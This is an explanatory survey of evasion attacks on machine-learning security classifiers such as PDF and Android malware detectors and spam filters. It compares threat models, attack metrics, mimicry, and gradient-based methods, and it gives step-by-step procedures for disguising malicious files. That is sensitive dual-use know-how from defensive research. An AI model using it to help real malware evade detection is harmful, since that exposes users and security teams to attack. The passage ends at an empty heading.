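# Classifier-specific and classifier-agnostic evasion: what knowing the model type is worth to an attacker

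## What an attacker may know about a classifier

In an evasion attack, someone alters an input to a trained machine-learning classifier so that the classifier wrongly labels it benign. Tampering with the training data is a separate attack, known as poisoning. The usual targets of evasion are security filters, which separate spam from legitimate email, malware from harmless software, or network intrusions from ordinary traffic. In a classifier-agnostic attack, the attacker makes the malicious input resemble benign ones, which takes no knowledge of how the classifier makes decisions. In a classifier-specific attack, the attacker computes the changes from the decision function of a particular model or kind of model. How much the extra knowledge helps depends a good deal on what "knowing the classifier" means, and researchers have meant several different things by it.

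### Features, scores and the decision boundary

Most classifiers of this sort take as input a list of numbers, called features, which a separate piece of software, the feature extractor, computes from the file or email. *Arms Race in Adversarial Malware Detection* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on malware detectors, gives the example of Drebin, a detector for Android apps. Each Drebin feature is 1 if the app has some property and 0 if it doesn't. One feature records whether the app requests permission to send text messages, another whether it calls the function that reads the phone's device identifier. The literature distinguishes the feature space, which contains these lists of numbers, from the problem space, which contains the real files, messages and traffic. A change that is easy to make to the numbers may be hard to make in a working file.

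The trained model then turns the features into a score, which the classifier compares with a threshold. In Li and colleagues' notation, the score lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as the probability that the file is malicious; the classifier labels the file malicious if the score reaches the threshold τ. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) uses a score g(x) that can take any real value and sets the threshold at zero, so an input x counts as legitimate if g(x) < 0 and malicious otherwise. The points where the score equals the threshold form the decision boundary. An attacker starts with an input on the malicious side and has to move it across while keeping whatever makes it useful. Biggio and colleagues add that the defender can catch an input just across the boundary by slightly adjusting the threshold, so a careful attacker aims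 for a score well below it.

A toy spam filter shows both kinds of attack. Suppose that the filter counts four words and computes

g = 3 × prize + 2 × click − 1 × meeting − 4 × invoice − 1,

where each word stands for the number of times it occurs in the message. A message with "prize" twice and "click" once scores 6 + 2 − 1 = 7, and the filter labels it spam.

A spammer who has never seen the formula can add words to the spam to match the word counts of a genuine email as closely as possible without losing the sales pitch. If the genuine email is a reminder that contains "meeting" three times, the score falls only to 4 and the filter still catches the message. If it is a bookkeeper's note that contains "meeting" once and "invoice" twice, the score falls to −2 and the message passes. This is a mimicry attack, a classifier-agnostic method that moves a malicious input's features towards those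 of a known benign input, and its success depends on which benign input the spammer happens to copy.

A spammer who has the formula doesn't need any genuine mail. "Invoice" has the most negative weight, so the spammer adds it twice. This lowers the score to −1, and the message passes with two added words, one fewer than the successful imitation needed. The attack is classifier-specific because the calculation relies on each word having one fixed weight, and a different type of filter would require a different calculation. Both spammers knew that the filter counts words, but the one with the formula also knew which words affect the score.

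### Four things that "knowing the model" can mean

Saying that an attacker knows the model may mean that they know its type, its hyperparameters, its trained parameters or the defences around it. PDFrate, an online service that estimates how likely a PDF file is to be malicious, illustrates the differences. *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier* (Šrndić and Laskov, 2014) uses it as the target.

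PDFrate's model type is the random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on each file. Its hyperparameters, the settings that engineers fix before training, include the number of trees (1,000) and the number of randomly chosen features that the algorithm considers at each branching of a tree (43). The trained parameters are the questions and cut-off values in the trees. They depend on the training files and a good deal on chance, because each tree learns from a different random sample of the files. PDFrate's developers had proposed adding disguised malicious files to the training data as a defence, so that the forest would learn to recognise the disguise. Šrndić and Laskov did not know whether the online system used it.

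The same division applies to a support vector machine, a model that separates two classes by the surface with the widest margin between them. Its hyperparameters are its kernel (the function it uses to compare two inputs) and a couple of numerical settings. Its trained parameters are the training points that determine the surface's position, and the weights of those points.

An attacker who knows only a classifier's type, for example that PDFrate runs a random forest, cannot compute the score it will give a file. Knowing the type becomes useful once the attacker trains a surrogate, a model that stands in for the target, and training takes data. Šrndić and Laskov agree that an adversary who knows the classifier but has neither its training data nor a substitute gains little. Even the best-informed attacker in their study lacked the trained parameters and built a local copy using the classifier's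 type, software package, hyperparameters and training files. Because random-forest training relies heavily on chance, the copy's trees may differ from the deployed ones.

An attacker who knows an image classifier's type and parameters can still gain a great deal from knowing about its defences. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) examines ten methods for detecting adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a neural network misclassify them. Two of the methods train a network to recognise such inputs. On images of handwritten digits, these two detectors caught 98.5% and 98% of the attacks when the attacker had the image classifier but did not know that a detector existed. When the attacker accounted for the detector in computing the alterations, the attack succeeded every time, and the average size of the alteration rose by only about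 10%.

Not all published taxonomies separate the four. Li and colleagues record knowledge of the defence technique as a yes or no, but combine knowledge of the learning algorithm, its hyperparameters and its trained parameters into one number between 0 and 1. An attacker who knows only the model type and one who has most of the parameters both fall somewhere in the middle. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a report on standard terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), uses "white-box" for full knowledge of the system, including the training data, the model architecture and the hyperparameters. The term can also include knowledge of the defences. "Gray-box" covers everything between that and almost no knowledge. One of NIST's examples of a gray-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, and another has the parameters but not the training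 data, a difference that matters a great deal when assessing what the model type is worth.

### The eight scenarios of Šrndić and Laskov

Šrndić and Laskov divide a classifier system into three components: the set of features (F), the training dataset (T) and the classification algorithm with its parameters (C). An attacker's knowledge of each is either high or low, which gives eight scenarios. Each scenario is named after the components the attacker knows well. In FT, for example, the attacker knows the features and training data well but knows little about the algorithm. In O, the attacker knows little about any of the three.

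Šrndić and Laskov set no strict criterion for high knowledge. They count even incomplete knowledge as high if it gives the attacker a substantial advantage. PDFrate uses 202 features, of which its documentation describes 135. Šrndić and Laskov's software could set 35 of these to chosen values and could only increase another 33, but they still treat their knowledge of the features as high. They also knew 9,999 of the 10,000 training files. Li and colleagues offer a finer scale, which measures knowledge of a component as the fraction of it that the attacker has. On that scale, the figures above give about 0.67 for the features and practically 1 for the training data, though Šrndić and Laskov rate both as high.

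The study covers only the four scenarios in which the attacker knows the features.

| Scenario | What the attacker has | What the attacker has to replace |
|---|---|---|
| F | Features | Training data, with files from elsewhere; model type, with a guess |
| FT | Features and training data | Model type, with a guess |
| FC | Features, model type, implementation and hyperparameters | Training data, with files from elsewhere |
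| FTC | All of these | Trained parameters only, with a local copy |

The study did not test the other four scenarios (O, T, C and TC). An attacker who does not know the features would have to deduce them from the classifier's answers or measure how those answers respond to changes in the raw file, and Šrndić and Laskov knew of no technique for either. The study therefore does not measure how much it helps an attacker to know that a detector is a random forest without knowing which features it uses.

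Šrndić and Laskov ran the study's classifier-specific attack, GD-KDE, only in F and FT, the scenarios without C. GD-KDE follows the gradient of a model's decision function while staying near benign data, and they restricted it to these scenarios because the target, a random forest, has no usable gradient. In F and FT, the attacker does not use the model type, but trains a support vector machine as a surrogate, computes changes against it and hopes that they transfer, meaning that they also work on the target. In FC and FTC, where the attacker knows that the target is a random forest, Šrndić and Laskov ran only mimicry. Comparing FT with FTC tests the effect of the attacker's knowledge, which is a separate question from how mimicry and GD-KDE compare as methods.

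The attackers in these scenarios also have advantages that the letters do not show. In F and FC, they have a substitute dataset of the same size and composition as the original. They have unlimited time to train, tune and discard models on their own machines. They have also rebuilt the feature extractor, which Šrndić and Laskov describe as time-consuming expert work but only a small hurdle for a motivated attacker. Šrndić and Laskov also seem to have leaked a little information about the training data in scenario F. They rescaled the features for their support vector machines with averages and standard deviations from the original training set, and their description makes no exception for F, in which the attacker is not supposed to have that set. The attackers had no feedback from PDFrate to guide them, however, because they worked offline and sent it only the finished files.

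### Other ways of dividing partial knowledge

Biggio and colleagues had earlier listed what an attacker might know: some or all of the training set, the features, the type of learning algorithm and the form of its decision function, the trained model itself, and feedback such as the labels the classifier gives to samples the attacker chooses. They studied two combinations of these. An attacker with perfect knowledge has the features, the algorithm type and the trained model, and can compute the classifier's score g(x) directly. An attacker with limited knowledge has the features and the algorithm type but neither the trained model nor its training data. This attacker collects a surrogate dataset, trains a surrogate classifier on it and uses that classifier's score in place of the real one.

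The limited-knowledge attacker still knows a lot. They know the feature extractor and the model type, and their surrogate data come from the same underlying distribution as the defender's, as though they could sample from the same stream of mail or traffic. If the target answers queries, the attacker may also submit the surrogate samples and train on the labels it returns, which brings the surrogate model closer to the target. In Šrndić and Laskov's terms, this is scenario FC with unusually good substitute data and, optionally, queries. Because the attacker knows the model type under both perfect and limited knowledge, comparing the two scenarios measures how much it helps to know the trained model, but not how much it helps to know its type.

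*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017), a study of Android malware detection, orders five scenarios by increasing attacker knowledge, on the explicit assumption that a better-informed attacker can estimate the classification function more reliably and so needs to change each malware sample less. Most such gradings rest on the same assumption about attacker knowledge.

Carlini and Wagner present their threat models as following those of Biggio and colleagues, but the thing known or unknown is different. Their three adversaries differ in what they know about the detector that guards an image classifier:

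- The zero-knowledge adversary does not know that there is a detector and attacks the unprotected classifier.
- The limited-knowledge adversary knows which detection scheme is in place and how the defender trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
- The perfect-knowledge adversary also has the detector's parameters.

Despite the name, the "zero-knowledge" adversary has access to the image classifier's trained parameters and uses them to run a gradient attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) states this access explicitly. The limited-knowledge adversary has no access to the detector, so it trains a substitute in the same way as the original, on a separate training set of similar size and quality, hoping that examples that fool the substitute will also fool the original. Where the classifier and the detector are separate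 models, this adversary keeps full access to the classifier. These definitions are suited to measuring how much security the detector adds, but they have little bearing on what an attacker loses by not knowing what kind of classifier is in use.

Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues (2018), in *When Does Machine Learning FAIL?*, set out to make assumptions like these visible. Their model describes an attacker along four dimensions, whose initials give it its name:

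- Features: which features the attacker can read.
- Algorithm: which learning algorithm the attacker uses to craft samples, as a stand-in for the victim's.
- Instances: which labelled training examples the attacker has.
- Leverage: which features the attacker can change.

Each dimension comes with questions for researchers designing an experiment. Those under Algorithm include whether the attacker knows the algorithm class, whether the training algorithm is secret and whether the parameters are secret. This separates the model type from the trained parameters, which other taxonomies merge. Those under Features include which features the defender could keep secret and whether the attacker can obtain the exact values.

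Leverage has no letter in the F/T/C scheme, although Šrndić and Laskov discuss it as part of F. It deserves separate treatment because an attacker may be able to read a feature without being able to change it. For example, a program that predicts which software flaws criminals will exploit may draw features from public databases that the attacker cannot edit. Suciu and colleagues note that features beyond the attacker's control can cancel out the effect of those the attacker has changed. Having too few training examples causes a different problem. The attacker's surrogate may have gaps that the real model lacks, and the attacker will then overrate an attack that exploits them.

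Suciu and colleagues looked for unstated assumptions in earlier papers by checking whether each one states the attacker's limits along a given dimension and whether it tests the attack along that dimension. For example, Carlini and a co-author state clearly that their evasion attack needs the complete model, and training data are irrelevant to it, but they do not discuss what the attacker knows about the features. Suciu and colleagues count that as an implicit assumption. They also criticize research on transfer for mostly varying the algorithm, when the security industry mostly hides its features. A commercial malware detector may use a publicly known architecture with private data, and mix ordinary features with undisclosed ones such as a file's reputation score. If they are right about industry practice, a real attacker may well know the model type, which is what experiments most often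 withhold. The FAIL model includes the number of queries among the attacker's budget constraints but has no dimension for offline computing time.

| Taxonomy | What varies | What every attacker has | Can it isolate the value of the model type? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Šrndić and Laskov | Training data, algorithm | Most features, a dataset of some kind, offline computing | Yes, for mimicry: F against FC, FT against FTC |
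| Biggio and colleagues | Trained model, training data | Features, model type, data from the right distribution | No |
| Carlini and Wagner | Knowledge of the detector | The image classifier, where it is separate from the detector | No |
| Suciu and colleagues | Features, algorithm, instances, leverage | Offline computing | Yes, if the other three dimensions stay fixed |

### The ambiguity of "black-box"

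Many papers skip these distinctions and call an attack "black-box". The term means that the attacker cannot look inside the model, but it doesn't specify whether the attacker can query it. Under NIST's definition, a black-box attacker has minimal or no knowledge of the system and "might" have query access.

The term "black-box" is used for attackers with different knowledge and access. *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (2021) defines a black-box attacker as one who knows nothing about the victim model but has access to its inputs and outputs. *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a "binary black-box" attacker who knows nothing about the model but may probe it without limit. Carlini and Wagner call their limited-knowledge attack "black-box" even though it uses no queries and relies entirely on a substitute model.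 In *Resisting Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks using Diverse Decision Boundaries* (2022), a black-box adversary is one who is unaware that a defence exists. Attackers described as black-box also differ in what they know about the features. Suciu and colleagues found one in the literature with the full feature representation and another with only the raw data.

*SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), which surveys 164 attacks on image classifiers, is the fullest attempt to categorize what an attacker may know. It first divides attackers by whether they have interactive access to the classifier. Someone who writes malware to get past a company's internal detector may have no way of testing it beforehand, and Suya and colleagues consider this the hardest setting. At the other extreme, a vendor may ship a model that runs in an encrypted enclave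 on the customer's own hardware, where the customer can query it indefinitely but cannot read its parameters. Services that limit the rate of queries, charge for them or watch for suspicious patterns fall between these extremes.

Being able to query the classifier changes how useful other knowledge is. An attacker who can test a thousand candidates against the real system may not care whether it is a random forest or a neural network, whereas an attacker with one attempt has to rely on a surrogate and wants it to match closely. Queries also help with mimicry. Šrndić and Laskov point out that a few probes let the attacker confirm that the target accepts the benign files chosen for imitation, or pick the best of several, though the defender may notice the probing.

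Attackers who can query a classifier differ in how much they learn from each answer. Suya and colleagues distinguish systems that return only a label, systems that return confidence scores for the few most likely classes, and systems that return scores for every class. PDFrate reports the percentage of trees that voted "malicious", which is more than a user needs to make a decision and, as Šrndić and Laskov remark, more than is prudent. Attacks that use more informative answers do not always succeed more in published tests. Suya and colleagues adapted a leading attack to use only the top class and its score. With up to 100,000 queries per attack, it did much better than the previous best method for that setting but worse than an existing attack that uses only labels. They take this as a sign that researchers have neglected the setting.

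Data are the other advantage that the label "black-box" tends to obscure. Suya and colleagues classify attacks by how much the attacker's data overlap with the target's and by whether the attacker has enough data to train a useful model. In many image attacks, the attacker downloads a ready-made model and so appears to need no data. If that model was trained on images much like the target's, the attacker benefits from those images indirectly, and Suya and colleagues classify the attack accordingly. They caution that suitable ready-made models may not exist in other fields, especially security-critical ones. Success rates from image research may therefore overstate how well a "black-box" attacker would do against a malware detector. Suya and colleagues also found no attacks designed for someone with plenty of data that only partly resemble the target's, which is perhaps the most realistic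 case.

Papers state how much offline computing an attacker has less often than they state their other assumptions about the attacker. Comparisons of transfer attacks usually give each method the same number of optimisation steps, although a step can take much longer in one method than in another. Suya and colleagues argue for equal running time instead, because a practical attacker wants the most success within a given period. They found that some attacks succeed more often when given time for more steps.

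All these quantities depend on the attacker as well as the system. In *FRAME* (Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai, 2025), a method for assessing the risks to machine-learning systems, the system's owner fills in a questionnaire for one threat actor at a time, such as an employee, a customer or an outsider. An employee may be able to copy a detector's training files, while a customer can only query the detector and an outsider can only guess about it.

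## How effectiveness and cost are measured

Both spammers in the toy example got a message past the filter, but which did better depends on the measure. The successful imitation lowered the score more (9 points against 8), while the attack computed from the formula lowered it more per added word (4 points against 3). Comparisons of real attacks have the same problem, with more measures to choose from.

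### Measures of effect

The evasion rate is the share of initially detected malicious inputs that the target labels benign after the attack. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 malicious files, and 360 of those 900 get through after an attacker alters them. The evasion rate is 40%, and the detection rate has fallen from 90% to 54%. A researcher who counts every file that passes, including the 100 that the detector missed from the start, will report 46% and wrongly attribute those earlier misses to the attack. Suya and colleagues avoid this by using only images that all the target models classified correctly before the attack.

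Some attacks succeed for reasons that have little to do with their method. One attack that Suya and colleagues ran starts by adding random noise to the image, before it receives any response from the target. This step alone succeeded about 35% of the time. An evasion rate is hard to interpret without such a baseline. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* includes two for Android malware: unmodified apps, and apps processed with a commercial tool that makes code harder to read but uses no information about the detector.

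The drop in score shows progress even when the input stays on the malicious side of the boundary. Scores from different models are not comparable, however, since one may be a percentage of trees and another a distance from a surface. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* divides the drop by the amount of change,

Δf = (f(x) − f(x′)) / ‖x − x′‖,

where x is the original list of features, x′ the altered one and ‖x − x′‖ the distance between them. For a linear classifier, this ratio can never exceed the largest weight, ignoring signs. If the weights are rescaled so that their sizes add up to 1, the largest lies somewhere between 1/d, when all d features count equally, and 1, when a single feature decides everything. In the toy filter, "invoice" carries 4 of the 10 points of total weight, or 0.4, whereas four equal weights would give 0.25.

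Detection and evasion rates also depend on the classifier's threshold. A detector that labels everything malicious has an evasion rate of zero, but it also flags every benign input. Researchers therefore usually set the threshold to give a fixed false-positive rate (the share of benign inputs wrongly flagged) and report the detection rate at that threshold. A security evaluation curve plots the detection rate against the strength of the attack, such as the number of features the attacker may change.

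The following table gives invented evasion rates for two attacks on the same detector.

| Threshold | False-positive rate | Changes allowed | Mimicry | Classifier-specific attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 10 | 25% | 60% |
| 0.3 | 3% | 10 | 22% | 15% |
| 0.5 | 1% | 50 | 80% | 65% |

Here the classifier-specific attack stops altering a file once its estimated score falls just below 0.5, so most of the files it gets through are caught when the defender lowers the threshold to 0.3. With ten changes allowed, mimicry gets few files through, but they score about as low as benign files and mostly still evade detection at 0.3. With 50 changes allowed, mimicry gets more files through than the classifier-specific attack. The classifier-specific attack relies on a surrogate, and further changes do little to help files on which the surrogate and the target disagree.

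*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* condenses the whole curve into one number, the average of the classifier's performance as the attacker's limit rises from 1 changed feature to some maximum M:

S = (1/M) × (A₁ + A₂ + … + A_M),

where A_m is the performance when the attacker may change up to m features. The average is convenient for tuning a classifier but depends on M, and it can conceal a crossing. Averaging the two budgets in the table at the 0.5 threshold puts the classifier-specific attack ahead, by 62.5% to 52.5%, although an attacker who can afford 50 changes would do better with mimicry.

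How attacks rank also depends on the attacker's aim. Li and colleagues distinguish attacks that look for the smallest change that achieves evasion from attacks that try to make the classifier as wrong as possible. The first kind will have an advantage when attacks are ranked by number of changes, and the second when they are ranked by how far they lower the final score.

### The number and size of changes

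For yes-or-no features such as Drebin's, researchers count how many the attacker changed. In an image, every pixel can change a little, so they usually limit the largest change to any one pixel (the ℓ∞ norm) or the straight-line distance between the original and altered images (the ℓ2 norm). These figures measure how much the result differs from the original, but they may not reflect the attacker's effort.

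Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, give two reasons for keeping changes small when altering images and text. People decide the correct label, so an altered picture of a cat must still be recognisable as a cat. People also often see the same picture or text that the classifier receives, and would notice heavy tampering. Neither reason applies to malware, because a file is malicious if it does harm when it runs, however its bytes look to a person. A sample with 1,000 changed bytes is as useful to the attacker as one with ten, provided it still works. Malware authors already use encryption and interchangeable pieces of code to produce many variants of the same program.

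An attack that changes few bytes can also take a lot of work. Nasr and colleagues designed an attack against Magika, the neural network that identifies file types for Gmail's malware scanners. It succeeded in 90% of cases with 13 changed bytes, but it found those bytes by repeated gradient calculations on a model whose exact parameters the attacker had. An attacker without the model might find it easier to alter thousands of bytes with an existing tool. Nasr and colleagues still report how success varies with the number of bytes changed. Evasion generally gets easier as the attacker alters more of the file, so success with few changes shows that a model is fragile, and the count gives a common scale for comparing defences.

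Some feature changes are harder than others. In Android apps, according to *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, adding a feature is generally safe, since an unused permission does not affect what the app does. Removing one may disable a function the malware needs, and a mistake can cause Android's integrity checks to close the app. Most cost measures count additions and removals equally, though removals may take far more skill.

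### Whether the changed object still works

Evading the detector is useless if the malware no longer runs, so an attack on real files needs a second measure, the share of altered files that still work. If 80 of 100 altered files pass the detector and 50 of those 80 still work, the attacker has 50 usable files. A study that altered only the lists of numbers representing the files would report 80, because it would have no altered files to run.

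Li and colleagues set out the assumptions behind such feature-space results. These include an oracle that can tell whether two files do the same thing, in practice a malware analyst or a sandbox (an isolated machine for running suspicious programs). They also include that changes to a file can be measured and that slightly altered files have nearly the same features, so that distance between features can stand in for distance between files. The most demanding assumption is that feature extraction is invertible, meaning that the attacker can turn an altered list of features back into a legitimate file.

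Invertibility often fails because features depend on one another. If the toy spam filter also measured message length, adding "invoice" twice would raise that feature too, and a calculation that treated each feature separately would predict the wrong score. Li and colleagues note that researchers often overlook such dependencies, so the features of the rebuilt file differ from those the attack computed. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) proves necessary and sufficient conditions for attacks on real objects to exist, and introduces the term "side-effect features" for features that change as a by-product of making a workable object.

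Feature-space results can therefore overstate how well either kind of attack would work in practice, possibly by different amounts. A classifier-specific attack may choose a combination of feature values that no working file has ever had. Mimicry copies values that occur together in at least one real file, though that file did not also have to carry malicious code. Only tests on rebuilt files can show which attack's results are overstated more.

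### The price of a query

Researchers have long measured attacks that query the target by the total number of queries. The earliest attack on classifiers that return only a label needed more than 100,000 of them to find small changes reliably, and later methods reduced the number by a factor of between ten and a thousand. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that the total is the wrong thing to count when the target is a security system. A social network will accept hundreds of holiday photographs from one account without concern, but a few images that its filter flags as pornographic can get the account suspended. They propose the cost

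Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of all queries and c₀ the base cost of each, while Q_flagged is the number that the classifier labels as bad and c_flagged the much larger penalty for each of those.

Existing attacks look inefficient by this measure. Debenedetti and colleagues ran five of them on an image classifier, counting a query as flagged if the classifier assigned it to the class the attacker wanted to escape, and found that between 50% and 84% of queries were flagged. Part of the reason is that the attacks use binary search to locate the decision boundary between flagged and unflagged images, repeatedly testing the midpoint of an interval and then halving it. Locating the boundary to one part in 1,000 takes about ten queries, of which about half are flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues replace this with a walk in small steps from the unflagged side,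 which may take up to 1,000 queries but stops at the first flag.

Debenedetti and colleagues tested the original and modified versions of an attack called RayS on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 images. For the same size of image change, the original attack needed 225 queries, 172 of them flagged, and the modified one needed 311, with 79 flagged. The modified attack therefore costs less once the penalty for a flag is about equal to the base cost of a query. Meta restricts an account after seven violations, so they estimate that the modified attack would use up about 12 accounts and the original about 25. The estimate is hypothetical because the detector they queried was a paid service intended for such images, with no penalty for sending them.

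The trade-off is much worse for attacks that keep the ℓ2 distance small. The variant with the fewest flagged queries cut them by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 but made at least several hundred times as many unflagged ones. Debenedetti and colleagues think this is worthwhile only if a flagged query costs roughly 1,000 times as much as an unflagged one. They guess from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that the true ratio is between 1,000 and 10,000, which makes such attacks borderline at best. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that their method is not designed for arbitrary cost ratios and presents attacks that minimise the total cost for any ratio.

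An attacker who works entirely offline, by mimicry or with a surrogate, sends no flagged queries while preparing the attack, but Debenedetti and colleagues point out that transfer attacks have limited success. If the attacker trains the surrogate on labels from the target, the target will flag the malicious examples that the training set has to include. The target also flags each finished file that fails to evade it, so an offline attacker who needs ten attempts may still be flagged nine times.

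### Data, computing time and labour

Attackers must obtain data to train a surrogate model, but published figures seldom show how much an attack needs. Suya and colleagues found a lack of experiments that vary the amount of data and show how success falls as it shrinks. They recommend comparing methods designed for scarce data with methods designed for plentiful data, under both scarce and plentiful data.

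Accounting for computing time can be enough to reverse the ranking of two attacks. Suya and colleagues compared two gradient attacks on surrogate image models, MIDI-FGSM and SMI-FGSM. MIDI-FGSM was slightly behind after 100 steps each, but it ran nearly twice as fast and came out ahead when both had 30 minutes for each batch of five images. They saw a similar reversal between two attacks that query the target for labels. BayesOpt, which does a lot of local computation to choose each query, succeeded more often when queries were few, but RayS succeeded far more often within a given running time. BayesOpt would therefore suit an attacker who fears detection, while RayS would suit one who has a copy of the model in a sealed enclave.

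More computation does not always help, and an offline attacker cannot easily tell when to stop. In Suya and colleagues' experiments, the altered images fooled the surrogates almost at once, long before success against the target peaked. Against a target trained to resist such attacks, success peaked after about ten steps, although the attack still seemed to be improving when measured on the surrogates. Local results therefore cannot reliably replace tests on the target. In the PDFrate study, too, the attackers' local estimates were too optimistic.

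Expert labour is the hardest part of an attack to measure. Rebuilding PDFrate's feature extractor took specialist work that counts of changes or queries don't include. Nasr and colleagues assume that one person writes the malware and another disguises it, because the two jobs require different skills. Their figures therefore cover only the disguise. Malware designed with the detector in mind might need less disguise.

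### What a fair comparison holds equal

To find out whether a classifier-specific attack beats mimicry, an experiment has to give both attackers the same conditions in at least five respects:

- Editable features: if one attacker may remove features and the other may only add them, the result partly measures that freedom. Li and colleagues conclude that the success of practical attacks depends largely on how freely the attacker can alter the real file.
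- Starting inputs: files that score just above the threshold are easy for any attack, so both have to start from the same ones.
- Change budget: the limit has to be the same and in the same unit.
- Query access: both attackers need the same number of queries and equally detailed answers.
- Number of attempts: a method that succeeds 20% of the time will succeed at least once in ten independent attempts about 89% of the time.

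Mimicry makes repeated attempts easy because the attacker can copy one benign file after another. If the attacker submits every version and keeps whichever passes, this counts as querying because the choice depends on the target's classifications. If the attacker uses a surrogate model to choose which version to submit, the attack takes only one attempt, but it relies on a model and is no longer purely classifier-agnostic.

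*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* meets most of these conditions by design. Its mimicry, limited-knowledge and perfect-knowledge attackers all try to lower a weighted sum of the same features, under the same limits on what they may change. The mimicry attacker weights each feature by how much more common it is in malware than in benign apps, the limited-knowledge attacker takes the weights from a surrogate classifier, and the perfect-knowledge attacker takes them from the target itself. The perfect-knowledge result is an upper bound on the damage, so the other two results can be compared with it. The mimicry attack is also stronger than the usual kind, which merges a malicious app with a benign one, so the study probably gives a smaller estimate of the value of knowing the classifier than a comparison with ordinary mimicry would.

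Suya and colleagues show that the result of a comparison can depend on whether both attacks have the same resources. The paper that introduced ODS-RGF, an attack that uses four surrogate models to guide its queries, reported that it beat the Square Attack, which uses no surrogates. Suya and colleagues gave the Square Attack the same four models in the simplest way they could. They first tried images crafted on the surrogates, then used queries only for those that failed.

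| Attack | Uses surrogates | Success | Average queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square Attack | No | 100% | 2,317 |
| ODS-RGF | Yes | 97.7% | 1,242 |
| Square Attack after transfer | Yes | 100% | 117 |

Most of the apparent merit of ODS-RGF came from having surrogates, and a simpler method that used them needed less than a tenth of the queries. A study could mislead in the same way if it gave surrogate data only to the classifier-specific attacker, because a mimicry attacker with the same data could choose better files to copy.

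Suya and colleagues also criticise tests that are too easy. When the allowed change was generous, almost every attack they ran on ordinary image models approached 100% success, so the results did not distinguish the attacks. Halving the allowed change brought some below 60%, and against a model trained to resist attack, the best and worst attacks differed by about 30 percentage points. The ranking of the attacks also changed between settings. All of this evidence comes from image classifiers, and Suya and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that people who adapt such attacks to malware use these tests to choose among them.

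## How the two kinds of attack work

Mimicry and gradient attacks both start from the features of a malicious input and change only those the attacker can edit. They differ in how the attacker chooses the new values.

### Mimicry

Biggio and colleagues take the term from network intrusion detection, where it means disguising malicious packets to match the characteristics of legitimate traffic. Šrndić and Laskov adapted the method to PDF files. For each malicious file, their attacker works as follows:

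1. Choose a benign file at random and extract its features.
2. Copy the values of all editable features into the malicious file's feature list in one step. A feature that the attacker can only increase keeps its old value if the benign one is lower.
3. Build a real file from the finished list.
4. Repeat with other benign files until there are 30 altered versions.
5. Score the 30 versions with a local classifier and submit only the one that scores best.

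The attacker completes the list before building the file because, with features edited one at a time, the side effects of each edit would disrupt the other edits.

*A Survey on Adversarial Attacks for Malware Analysis* (2021) describes mimicry as independent of the underlying classifier, which is true of steps 1 to 4. The attacker uses a local model only at step 5, to rank files that already exist. The ranking can still matter a great deal. If each of the 30 versions independently has a 20% chance of passing the target, at least one almost certainly will, and a perfect local ranking would find it. With a ranking unrelated to the target's, the attacker would have only a 20% chance, the same as with a single file.

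Knowing the target's model type can therefore help this attacker only in choosing among the 30 versions, by making the local model better at predicting how the target will classify them. Knowing the training data also helps with that choice, and it supplies benign files that the target has learned to classify as benign.

The word "mimicry" does not always refer to an offline attack. In *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025), the mimicry attacker repeatedly queries the target and adjusts the changes based on its responses, without needing gradients or the model's parameters. This attacker learns from the target what Šrndić and Laskov's attacker has to guess with a local model. In reverse mimicry, the attacker starts with a benign PDF and inserts malicious content into it.

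### Following the gradient

A model's gradient at a given input is a list of slopes, one for each feature, that show how fast the score rises as that feature increases. An attacker who wants a lower score moves the features against their slopes. GD-KDE, which Biggio and colleagues proposed in 2013 and Šrndić and Laskov later named, does this while favouring regions with many benign examples. It looks for the input x that minimises

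F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) × [k((x − x₁)/h) + … + k((x − xₙ)/h)]

subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max.

Here ĝ(x) is the surrogate's score, or the target's own score if the attacker has the model. x₁ to xₙ are benign examples, and the kernel k is largest when x coincides with a benign example and shrinks as x moves away. The bandwidth h sets how quickly it shrinks. The average of the kernels estimates how densely benign examples surround x, and λ sets the weight given to that density. The last line keeps x within distance d_max of the original malicious input x⁰.

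In experiments on PDF files, Biggio and colleagues measured distance by the number of keywords added and used the kernel exp(−distance/h) with h = 10. A benign file five keywords away contributes 0.61 to the sum, and one 50 keywords away contributes 0.007, so only close neighbours have much influence.

The attacker starts at x⁰, computes the gradient of F and takes a step of fixed length in the direction that lowers F fastest. If the step goes beyond d_max, the attacker moves the point back to the edge of the permitted region. The process repeats until F stops falling appreciably. Some features can only take whole numbers, so following the gradient may lead to an impossible value, such as 2.7 fonts. In that case, the attacker picks the feasible neighbour whose change agrees best with the gradient.

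This loop is the same for every differentiable model, but how the attacker calculates the gradient depends on the model type. For a linear model, the gradient is the list of weights and is the same everywhere. The attacker raises the count of the keyword with the most favourable weight until it reaches its limit, then moves to the next keyword. For a support vector machine with a curved boundary, the gradient depends on the input's distance from each training point that defines the boundary, so it changes at every step.

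For a neural network, the attacker calculates the slopes by working backwards through the layers with the chain rule. In the small network that Biggio and colleagues use as an example, the output g lies between 0 and 1, and every slope contains the factor g × (1 − g). That factor is 0.25 when the network is undecided but about 0.01 when g is 0.99. The score surface is therefore almost flat around inputs that the network confidently labels malicious, which is where an attacker usually starts.

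### What the density term does

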